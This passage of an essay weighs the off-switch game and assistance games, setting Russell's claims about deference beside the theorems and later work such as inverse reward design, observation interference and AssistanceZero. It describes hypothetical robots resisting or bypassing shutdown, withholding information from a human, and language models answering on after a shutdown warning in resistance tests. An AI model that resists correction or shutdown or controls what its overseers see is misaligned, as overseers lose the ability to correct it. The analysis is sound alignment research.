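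So designers who make a robot uncertain about its objective still face the basic difficulty of value learning, which is to write down a procedure that reaches the right answer. Many people wanted corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could do this reliably. One can still hope that the robot will remain uncertain through the period that matters, or that research into human judgement will keep up with AI and supply good enough priors. But designers who had a trustworthy prior might do better to let a limited system learn from it first, inspect what it had learned, and only then build a powerful agent.

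### Russell and Yudkowsky on the prior

Alexander discussed both camps in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. To explain Yudkowsky's objection, Alexander imagined an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to shut it down and point out that they would at least get the colour right if they were left in charge. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

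Russell objected that the AI in such examples is certain of something terrible. That could happen only if its designers had given it a prior that assigns probability zero to everything except people wanting paperclips of some colour. He thought this had little to do with off switches, beyond the familiar point that an AI with a fixed objective won't want people to switch it off. An AI with a sensible prior would keep asking permission and observing. Theorem 1 also covers the plan to stay on and keep learning, since "do nothing, keep observing" is an action the AI can propose. If it is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, people may object, and the AI should let them decide. If it is certain to be harmless, Russell saw no issue.

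Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking for. It can also predict that it will reach that point, so it will protect itself in the meantime. He thought that any learning rule people can currently state would leave the AI's average objective far from human values, and that maximising that average would destroy everything people care about.

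They also disagreed about whether it helps to have the AI learn values. Alexander had written that assistance games merely move the problem up a level, because designers who can't write down human values must now write down rules for inferring them. Russell compared the two tasks to guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number and writing a square-root algorithm. He said that by Alexander's standard, computer science has never made any progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would be progress towards an AI that nobody needs to correct. But he saw no progress on the off switch, because if designers left out a line of the rule, the AI would not let them put it back.

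Alexander didn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky would be right if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can't correct, and that Russell would be right otherwise.

The smaller models suggest that a prior can rule out the truth even when nobody has built anything absurd into it. Russell said that a prior should never do this, but one built on a fixed list of features does so whenever the list is incomplete. Milli and colleagues' robots ignored sensible orders for that reason. A designer could in principle use a prior that includes every objective a computer could represent, but no computer could update it. Even if one could, a wrong model of human error could lead the robot to the wrong objective.

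It is less clear how much damage a wrong model does. Russell noted that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that captures 99.9% of its value, the result is probably still far better than people could manage unaided. Yudkowsky expected the gap to be enormous. No argument in the exchange settles its size, and neither does Carey's −50, because he chose that number.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a reason to expect resistance to shutdown to be less dangerous than Yudkowsky thinks. An existential catastrophe would defeat many goals, including any that involve human welfare or preferences. An agent that resisted shutdown on the way to causing a catastrophe would have to give those goals no weight or let others outweigh them, and Thorstad regards both as strong assumptions that need their own defence. He also points out that a request can change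 what an agent wants to do. His dog, for example, picked something up in its mouth on a walk, then dropped it when asked. A robot that cares about human preferences at all has some reason to comply with requests too. This makes catastrophe less likely for a robot that is slightly wrong, but it doesn't help with the paperclip AI, which cares about human preferences only when it comes to colour.

### A safeguard that fails with the system

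The objection still holds for robots that have learned the wrong thing. A robot that has learned the right objective does little harm if it stops deferring, apart from the loss of whatever people value in control itself. But a robot whose prior or model of human error is wrong can treat correct orders as mistakes, so the same error can make the safeguard necessary and disable it.

In Carey's game, it matters a great deal whether the safeguard fails independently of the sign error. Suppose the shutdown module fails one time in a hundred, independently of the sign error, and the robot can't bypass it. The case that contributed −2.5 to the game's value now contributes −0.025, and the total is about 1.43. If shutdown instead depends on the robot's own judgement, the safeguard fails every time the sign error matters, and the total is −1.05.

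Deference still protects people against ignorance the designers anticipated. In Carey's game, a correct robot doesn't know θ, and listening to the human raises its expected payoff from 1 to 1.5. The theorem explains why the robot listens, but it offers no comparable protection against errors the designers didn't anticipate, which are the usual reason for wanting an off switch.

Yudkowsky thought a different kind of uncertainty might help. The robot would have to believe that its reasoning about the objective will come out wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, and that people reaching for the switch is a sign of this. But an ordinary Bayesian agent treats that sign as more evidence, updates on it, and trusts the result. Yudkowsky compared the belief he wanted to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die whether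 he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, because whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's position. Arbital leaves open whether any of them yields reasoning that would make a robot shut down.

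## Compare what was claimed with what was proved

Carey's faulty robot doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which is about a robot that maximises the human's payoff. A robot with a sign error maximises something else. But the faulty robot is a counterexample to Russell's (2019) claim in the New York Times that machines uncertain about their objectives "will always defer to humans". Much of the dispute about the off-switch game has been over claims like this one, so the fifth check is to look up the exact wording of supporters' and critics' claims about a result and compare it with the proof.

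### What the Berkeley group claimed

*The Off-Switch Game* claims in its introduction to show "very generally" that the robot has an incentive to leave its switch alone, "provided H is not too irrational", where H is the human. Even with that condition, "very generally" fits only half of the mathematics. Theorem 1 opens with the condition that the human is rational, and it then covers any belief the robot might have. Theorem 2 lets the human make mistakes, but only if the robot's belief is a normal distribution.

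"The Off-Switch Game" concludes in its abstract that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives "leads to safer designs". This is true within the game. The first hotel robot asks, and a rational human then stops every bad booking. A robot that is certain the hotel's value is 10 will book it without asking if it thinks she might wrongly refuse, even when the true value is −40. The word "appropriate" matters because the group also warned that an underconfident robot would be ineffective.

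The claim about designs outside the game rests on the group's expectation that the model will generalise, which they marked with phrases such as "we believe". The insight they expected to carry over was that "agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions". That is advice to designers, and a theorem about one game supports it only to the extent that real systems resemble the game. In closing, they made a milder claim than in the abstract, calling systems with uncertain objectives "a promising area for research".

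### Russell's public claims

In his early talks, Russell used "provably beneficial" as the name of a goal. Russell (2017) wanted to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Another early set of his slides has asterisks on the first two words of the phrase "Provably* beneficial* AI". At a 2017 workshop, he also presented the theorem with its condition, which is that the human switches the robot off only if that leads to a better outcome by her true objective. Under that condition, it is in the robot's interest to let her.

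Two years later, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) presented the goal as the conclusion of a theorem. One slide shows a diagram of the off-switch game with the words "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" and states no condition on the human. Slides have little room for caveats, and Russell was clearly aware of the condition, since a later slide describes real humans as "computationally limited, irrational". But the theorem needs it. The same slides define a machine as beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives. Suppose hotels are actually worth between −60 and 40 to the human, but the second hotel robot believes the range is −10 to 90. If she is rational, the robot asks her, and she gains 8 on average. If she errs 2% of the time, the robot considers her too unreliable to ask and books immediately. She then loses 10 on average, so she would be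 better off without the robot.

*Human Compatible*, Russell's book of the same year, proposed three principles: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from human behaviour. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes, he wrote that an uncertain machine will show a kind of humility and "defer to humans and allow itself to be switched off". The passage leaves out the conditions, but it does describe a tendency that the theorem explains.

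The newspaper article went further. Russell called uncertainty about objectives "an essential feature of safe intelligent systems", meaning that a safe system needs it. In the next sentence he inferred that machines will always defer "no matter how intelligent they become", which follows only if uncertainty is enough by itself. Theorem 2 shows that it isn't. The robot with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 was uncertain, but it still did better by bypassing the noisily rational human.

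The claim about intelligence has even less support. A more intelligent robot will usually learn more about what the human wants, and the surer it becomes that an action is good, the less human error it tolerates. In the model, then, we have reason to expect a robot to defer less to a human who makes mistakes as it becomes more intelligent. The strong form of the claim was still circulating three years later, when Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quoted the passage on his blog. Russell makes a similar claim about assistance games on a lecture slide: "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" That may hold for a robot with the right formula and the right prior, but in Carey's game, a faulty robot that was smart enough to get around the switch did more harm than one that wasn't.

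The most precise of the strong claims is in the introduction to the fourth edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where Russell and Peter Norvig announce a proof that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". Taken literally, this is false in both directions, even within the off-switch game. The third hotel robot is uncertain about the human's objective, because it doesn't know whether the booking is worth 10 or 110 to her, but it has no incentive to ask. The robot that knows her tastes perfectly but hasn't heard about the building work next door is certain about her objective, yet it has a positive incentive to ask. Russell and Norvig are more careful in the relevant chapter. They work through the hotel example with a human who always answers correctly, and note that asking and booking are equally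 good if the robot is already certain that she will like the hotel.

In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wrote that an uncertain robot has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off. This phrase matches the first part of Theorem 1 and is weaker than the "positive incentive" on his slides. He still gave no condition on the human, although in the previous item in his list he noted that another result depends on assumptions about the robot's prior. He added that the robot will "in general" defer to human control. Elsewhere in the essay he mentioned that researchers have extended the model to imperfectly rational humans, citing *The Off-Switch Game*, but he didn't say that deference can fail when the human is imperfectly rational.

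### How others repeated it

Wängberg and colleagues correctly reported in 2017 that a useful robot must be neither too certain nor too uncertain of what the human wants. But their summary makes a small error in saying that a robot certain of what the human wants has a positive incentive to defer when the human is rational. The incentive is exactly zero, so the designer needs a rule for ties between deferring and not deferring.

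Teaching material tended to state the theorem without its conditions. An artificial intelligence course at the University of Lübeck reused Russell's diagram and taught that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off, again without the condition that the human is rational. Its slide is more careful in one respect than Russell's 2019 slide, which said that a robot with uncertainty about its objective won't disable its switch. The Lübeck slide labels this a claim and changes "uncertainty" to "appropriate uncertainty".

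Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) state that assistance games "can solve this problem", meaning the off-switch problem. One way to test that is to go back to the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a solution:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button. The off-switch game assumes this, since a robot that has deferred can't ignore the answer.
- The agent has no incentive to prevent the press. This is what Theorem 1 shows, for a rational human.
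- The agent has no incentive to bring the press about. The robot in the game can switch itself off, and the theorem shows that it gains nothing by doing so. But it has no way to frighten or persuade the human into doing it.
- The agent builds only successors that obey shutdown too. The game has no successors.
- Otherwise the agent does its normal work. The robot does carry out the actions that the human approves.

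So the theorem establishes one condition and parts of others, for an ideal overseer. It contributes to work on the shutdown problem, and the slides describe its mechanism fairly, but the word "solve" greatly overstates the result.

Two recent papers cite the result in different ways. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that uses a machine-learning model to estimate a human's payoffs from what she communicates. Its conclusion correctly states that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch, but that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes from this that AI systems in general should not be built on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, because such models risk disabling their own off switches.

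That warning is less precise than the results behind it. In the paper's game, any decision not to defer counts as disabling the switch, but most machine-learning models have no such option. A model that sorts photographs without estimating its own uncertainty may sort them badly, but it can't disable a switch. Readers may also take the warning to mean that uncertainty is sufficient, when the paper has shown only that it is necessary. A model could report its uncertainty accurately, conclude that a hotel is worth between 10 and 110, and book it without asking.

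Clark's 2026 paper is the careful example. It argues that an agent with a settled goal has reason to weaken human control over it. Clark exempts agents that are truly unsure what their objectives are, provided that their beliefs are well calibrated and the human is rational, and credits both conditions to earlier work on the off switch. Theorem 1 doesn't require the robot's probabilities to be accurate, only that the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. But accuracy matters once the human makes mistakes, so it is sensible to include the calibration condition. A shorter version of the claim in the introduction omits both conditions, which does little harm because the full statement comes shortly before it.

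### Objections that went too far

The textbook's "if and only if" also led one commenter in an online discussion to overreact. They thought the argument "cannot actually be a proof", because it is trivial to make a machine without any uncertainty accept shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. They also thought that uncertainty about objectives didn't help with any part of the alignment problem they cared about. Others replied that the textbook was analysing one particular incentive in a simple story about a hotel. The proof is correct, but the "if and only if" sentence announcing it is wrong.

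The proposed alternative also omits how the Berkeley result improved on earlier work. Soares and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that an agent rewarded for being shut down has a reason to prevent shutdown if the reward is too small and to provoke it if the reward is too large. Unless manipulation itself lowers the agent's utility, only a reward of exactly the right size avoids both problems, and it leaves the agent indifferent to shutdown.

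The first hotel robot, by contrast, strictly prefers to ask a rational human and still does useful work. *The Off-Switch Game* draws this contrast explicitly. The preference later turned out to be fragile, but a critic who treats the theorem as one more way of rewarding shutdown still misses this difference.

Critics also deserve less credit for objections that the Berkeley group had already raised. The group had analysed human error, and had listed repeated interaction, misspecification and other sources of information among the limits of their model. A critic who points out in 2026 that the theorem assumes a rational human is repeating an assumption stated in the theorem's first line. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* names repeated interaction as the next question to tackle, but the Berkeley group had announced the same plan nine years earlier, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell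 and colleagues had already studied a version of it in 2017.

But a limitation stated in one sentence leaves much for others to work out. Carey worked out how misspecification would defeat the switch, Freedman and Gleave discussed what happens when asking questions lowers the payoff, and Garber and colleagues analysed what happens when the robot knows something the human doesn't. These later papers weakened the case for the off-switch game, and a careful reader could not have found their results in the original paper. Its footnote on differing information considered only a robot that lacks a fact the human has.

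### What researchers close to the work thought of it

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, the paper's first author, Hadfield-Menell, called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They help researchers state assumptions precisely, see what can go wrong and decide what to study, such as better ways of estimating uncertainty about what people want. He didn't claim that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A system dangerous enough to cause one would need to track its uncertainty far better than existing inference methods allowed.

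Hadfield-Menell also said the paper was partly meant to answer sceptics, a purpose that readers looking for a solution tend to miss. When Russell talked to other AI researchers about existential risk, they kept replying that people could just turn a dangerous system off. The paper was meant to show them, in simple mathematics, that a system with a fixed task has a reason to prevent this. When Filan asked whether it had worked, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really". He thought the sceptics had mostly moved on to other concerns, and recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as a reply from the other side.

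Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, said its result differs from the indifference results because the robot can learn more about its utility from the human, whereas the agent in the 2015 model can't get any more information about its own. Filan suggested that a robot which had learned everything it could from the human would end up back in the 2015 model. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, which would give the robot something new to learn. He added that if designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was really gone, they wouldn't need an off switch. He also conceded that what these models assume about an agent's beliefs is "quite unclear", and thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that end up behaving as fully rational agents, which are the kind of agent both theorems are about.

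(Even an author's account needs checking against the paper. Hadfield-Menell recalled the section on designers as a test of whether to overestimate or underestimate the human's error rate, and said he would have to look up the answer. The published plots vary the robot's uncertainty about the payoff instead.)

Rohin Shah, who had argued that assistance games have real benefits, called them "math poetry about what we want". He compared them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called English poetry. In his view, neither explains how to build a friendly AI. He wasn't troubled that an assistive robot might refuse to shut down, and gave the example of a toddler who angrily wishes its parents were dead but would be no better off if they died. But this assumes that designers have correctly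 specified the possible rewards and how human behaviour depends on them. Shah wrote that nobody knows how to do that, so assistance games are "not a solution to alignment". He also thought the margin for error might be very narrow, though he wasn't sure that a slightly wrong model would lead a robot to think people don't mind being murdered.

Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at CHAI whose advisers included Russell, took up Shah's phrase after Alexander's article appeared. He saw the off-switch game as a description of why people want corrigibility, not as an algorithm to implement. People want an AI to shut down on request because they think it is probably about to do something they don't want. His view was closer to Yudkowsky's than to Russell's, and he preferred methods that still work when designers get the AI "a fair bit wrong".

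He also warned against treating CHAI as a single agent pursuing assistance games. He estimated that fewer than half of its members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as people), and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games, which is about one member in eight at most. He mentioned an informal survey by another student at the centre, in which two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. These are one student's rough figures from around 2022, but they are enough to show that an objection to the theorem isn't an objection to everything the centre does. They also suggest that many people who knew the idea well were less confident in it than its best-known advocate.

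### The claims side by side

| Claim | Who made it | Conditions omitted | Does the theorem support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a rational human is never worse, and is better if the action might be good or bad | *The Off-Switch Game* | None | Yes |
| Appropriate uncertainty "leads to safer designs" | *The Off-Switch Game* | A sufficiently reliable human | Yes in the game; beyond it, only if the model generalises |
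| "Robot is provably beneficial" | Russell, 2019 slides | A rational human; some doubt about whether the action is good | Only with the conditions restored |
| Uncertain machines "will always defer", however intelligent | Russell, New York Times | A reliable human; a sound prior; doubt that lasts | No |
| A positive incentive "if and only if" the machine is uncertain about the objective | *Artificial Intelligence* | A rational human; an action that might be bad; no doubt about the facts | Not as worded, in either direction |
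| Assistance games "can solve" the off-switch problem | Rose-Hulman | A rational human; a sound prior; no manipulation or successors | No |
| Models that ignore uncertainty risk disabling their off switches | *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* | A human who errs; a system able to disable its switch | Only for systems like the robot in the game |
| Uncertain agents prefer to defer if they are calibrated and the human is rational | Clark | None that matters | Yes |
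| Uncertainty about objectives doesn't help with alignment | A commenter on the textbook | The cases in which it does help | No; it helps in the game, and the theorem leaves the rest open |

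## Check whether the idea led to working systems and further results

If assistance games are mainly an analytical tool, as Hadfield-Menell told Filan, it is fair to judge them by what researchers have done with them since, so the sixth check looks at that later work. A deep idea should yield results that nobody built into it, and an idea about safe AI should eventually help somebody build something. Some of the later work supports the broad approach of treating human wishes as unknown but doesn't test whether a robot defers, so the approach and the claim about deference need separate scores.

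### What a builder has to supply

The hotel robots came with a range of possible payoffs and a single yes-or-no decision. Somebody building a real one would need:

- a set of possible reward functions that includes the right one, or something close to it;
- a prior over that set;
- a model of what the human does under each reward function, including her mistakes;
- a way of planning that allows for what the robot will learn later.

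The set of reward functions is already a problem. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) noted that a person's goal is hard to infer when there are many possible goals or when the candidates are hard to specify. They avoided the problem by having the robot increase the person's ability to control her surroundings, whatever her goal is.

Researchers worked on planning first. When several agents share a payoff but see different things, finding their best joint strategy can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible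 θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem for one agent with a hidden state. Each hidden state combines a world state and a value of θ. For any pair of human and robot strategies, the coordinator has a plan that earns as much.

The coordinator has to choose among whole rules because what the robot can infer from an action depends on what the human would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, if she fetches bread, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich only if she would have fetched something else for soup. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on her entire policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

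The reduced problem is slow to solve because the coordinator must choose a rule that gives the human's action for every possible recipe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing in each round. With two possible recipes, the human has 4² = 16 possible rules and the robot has 4 actions, so the coordinator chooses among 64 combinations. With ten recipes there are about 4.2 million, and exact methods take time exponential in the number of combinations.

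Malik and colleagues found a shortcut. A planner that works backwards from the end of the game has already computed how the robot would respond to anything the human might do. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action instead of trying every rule, which leaves only the robot's 4 actions to choose from, however many recipes there are. The shortcut also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her probability of choosing each action depends on how good it is. Malik and colleagues reported speedups of several orders of magnitude for exact methods. In the solutions, the human sometimes took a worse action to teach the robot, as in the paperclip example.

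*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents efficient algorithms for a human and a robot to learn over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. But a guarantee about payoffs doesn't ensure that the robot defers to the human. For example, the second hotel robot gets 40 out of a possible 40.5, or 99%, by booking without asking.

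### Treating the reward function as evidence

The off-switch game starts with a robot that is already uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a source for that uncertainty. A designer writes a reward function and tests it in some training environment. The robot treats the function as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes that the function leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, and stays unsure about anything the tests couldn't reveal.

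In symbols, let w be the weights in the true reward function and v the weights that the designer wrote down. The robot assumes that

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward in training if the robot follows v]),

where a larger β now means a more competent designer. Bayes' theorem turns this into a belief about w.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map contains no lava, but the test map is 5% lava. A robot that follows her reward formula literally may drive straight through it. A robot using inverse reward design treats the weight on lava as uncertain, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. In simulations, this robot avoided lava reliably when it could identify each type of terrain. It also did better than the literal robot when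 it received only 50 raw numbers for each square. The advantage was harder to obtain when the designer's formula used a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from its beliefs, because uncertainty alone did not keep it off the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward would still have acted on the average of its possible reward functions.

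Carey's sign error shows how much this matters. Suppose the designer had tested the faulty formula, 2 + 52θ, only in cases where θ is 0. The correct formula, 2 − 52θ, gives the same value there, so a robot that initially considered the two formulas equally likely would still do so. If θ is 1, the risky action has an expected value of (54 − 50)/2 = 2, while the safe action is worth 1, so a robot that acts alone and maximises expected value takes the risky action. A robot that plans for the worst case assumes the risky action is worth −50 and chooses the safe one. But if a rational human orders the safe action, even the robot that maximises expected value will obey, because her order makes sense only under the correct formula.

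Inverse reward design can fix one of the failures that Carey found, provided the robot's set of reward functions includes the correct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this requirement, and also that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot's choices can also depend on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. If she shifts the scale so that one action always scores 0, the robot will take that action unless the alternative is better under every reward function it considers.

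### Learning while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compared assistance games with reward learning, in which a system first estimates a reward function from human feedback and then maximises the estimate. A robot in an assistance game learns and acts in the same process, so it can start on work that will be useful whatever the human turns out to want, and leave the rest until it knows more. The one-round theorem doesn't cover this behaviour, because its robot has only one action to consider.

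They also proved a result that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) later relied on. Once the modeller has fixed how the human behaves, finding the robot's best strategy is a POMDP in which the human is part of the environment, as in the work of Fern and colleagues. Nobody then has to plan the human's moves, but the robot's strategy is only as good as the model of the human.

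### Reasons to hide information

The link with the value of information doesn't remove every incentive for a robot to control what the human sees, though the Berkeley group had expected it to remove any incentive to mislead her about her preferences. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a robot that fully shares her goals might still control what she sees. In its games, as in Garber and colleagues', each player may know something that the other doesn't.

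The robot may have no way to tell the human something except by changing what she sees. In one example, she wants to install one of several versions of a program. The robot knows which versions are incompatible with her other software, so it removes them from her list, and she picks one that works. If the robot can send her messages freely, it never needs to do this.

Another reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a great deal whether a job runs on a graphics processor or an ordinary one, but has only a weak preference between brands. Both available machines have ordinary processors. The robot will later have to choose a machine for her, so it disguises one as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This incentive disappears if she can tell the robot what she wants, or if the two have agreed on a code in which her choices signal her preferences. But asking each time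 could be tiresome if there are many decisions, and few people would use their choice of computer as a code.

The last reason is that the human makes mistakes. One of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her a full manual, which gives the exact value of each setting, or a summary, which identifies only the better one. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she compares an average of 4 with 0 when given the summary, and her choice is worth about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she often picks the wrong setting when the better one is worth only 1, and the average falls to about 3.86, so the robot withholds the manual.

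These examples appear to conflict with Good's theorem that free information never hurts an ideal agent. For the software list, Emmons and colleagues resolved the conflict by distinguishing a single act from a whole strategy. The human learns less from a shortened list if she doesn't know why versions are missing, but more if she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible ones. They proved that there is always a best pair of strategies that avoids interference at the level of whole strategies. They preferred "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the robot's strategy can still form accurate probabilities. That condition is hard to meet for someone using an AI system whose strategy she can't inspect.

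The same paper contains a more reassuring example. A robot is about to install software on a machine that doesn't record errors, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 to the human if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. If she can't tell which happened, her best choice is not to run it, which gives a payoff of 0. If the robot turns on error logging, she runs the experiment only when it will work, and her expected payoff rises to 0.5, so the robot turns logging on.

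This work is evidence that assistance games are a fruitful framework, because researchers used them to find an incentive that the original model couldn't show and to work out when it disappears. The same work is also a reason not to take Theorem 1 as reassurance about manipulation, so a useful framework can lower confidence in the proposal that made it famous.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. A human and a robot are characters in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where the human is building a house. Only the human can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. An action earns 1 if it brings the world one step closer to the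 finished house and loses 1 if it takes the world one step further away. The plans come from houses that people had built in an earlier study, with separate houses for training and testing.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The robot learned to build almost nothing, apparently because its early guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong and lost points. They then rewarded the robot only for its own blocks. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the robot might gain by stopping the human from acting so it could do the work itself. Even with this change and an extra training signal for placing the right blocks, the robot built only 7% of the house.

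Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating moves, which requires knowing the rules and the score. Here the score depends on a plan that the robot can't see, so the robot has to predict it:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each position, and what the human will do next.
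2. The robot simulates possible futures. It tries actions that look promising or that it has seldom tried, draws the human's replies from the network's predictions, and scores each step by averaging over the houses she might want.
3. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates its value, and the robot revises its estimates for the actions that led there.
4. After 100 simulations, the robot favours the actions that it tried most often.
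5. After playing for a while, the algorithm compares the network's predictions with the real plan, the human's real actions and the rewards earned, and adjusts the network. It also trains the network to suggest the actions that the simulations favoured. The robot then plays again.

Training took far more games than people could play, so the robot needed a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of the games with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models. Models that only maximised reward predicted people badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75%.

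They then compared AssistanceZero with two robots trained in ways that resemble current AI products. One predicted the human's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, much as a programming tool completes a line of code. Another started from that model and learned to imitate the experienced helper. Each worked with the simulated human on 1,000 houses:

| Robot | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the robot |
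|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, and then alone, with the imitating robot, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitating robot 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. (A caption in the paper describes AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the main text more fairly calls the gap sizeable.)

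This is good evidence that assistance games can produce a useful robot at a scale many researchers had thought out of reach. But the experiment did not test deference. The robot can't propose an action and wait for approval, and the human has no off switch. Her closest equivalent is breaking a block the robot has placed. If the robot has built the walls too high and she removes one block, it removes the others. So it treats correction as evidence about what she wants, which is one ingredient of the off-switch argument. But it never has to choose between accepting a correction and avoiding one, and its mistakes do little lasting harm, since removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it.

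The experiment also supplied most of what a builder would lack in other settings. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the robot's prior was about right. During training, the algorithm could check the robot's guesses against the actual plans. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has a full set of correct answers about what people might want to check against. The experiment was a harder test of the model of the human, because the robot had to work with real people, and the model passed.

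### How developers train language models

Developers train leading language models differently. They first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function to people's judgements of which responses are better, and train the model to score highly on it. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

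No training step requires the model to assign probabilities to different human payoffs, or to calculate how a person's answer would change those probabilities. The model may learn to do something similar, since some understanding of what people want helps it predict text and please annotators. But nobody computes G, L or Δ for such a model, and a designer can't increase its incentive to defer by widening its prior.

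Laidlaw and colleagues see this as a weakness. Annotators can mistake a bad response for a good one, which rewards the model for misleading them. Judging one response at a time also discourages the model from asking what the user meant. They suggest training language models in an assistance game instead, with chat messages as the actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. A model that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge. The judge is a new source of error, though, because if it misunderstands the task, the model learns from a misspecified reward.

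The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can count as a method for solving assistance games, with the annotator's comparisons as her moves. The Minecraft study also didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF. Its baseline was trained only by imitation, because it is hard to say which of two single actions, such as a step left or a step up, is more helpful. So the study gives developers a reason to try assistance games on language models, but it doesn't show that they would work better than RLHF.

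### Shutdown tests

Researchers can also test directly whether language models let people shut them down. Thorstad discusses one such test, by Schlatter and colleagues. The model answers a series of questions, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, it is told that using the command again will run a script that shuts it down. The testers count a run as resistance if the model answers later questions anyway, and the resistance rate is the share of such runs. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

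Thorstad accepts that the finding suggests some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. But he thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also separates the finding from two stronger claims. The first is that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless somebody intervenes. The second is that they will probably resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. A model that keeps answering questions after a shutdown warning gives little direct evidence about the second claim.

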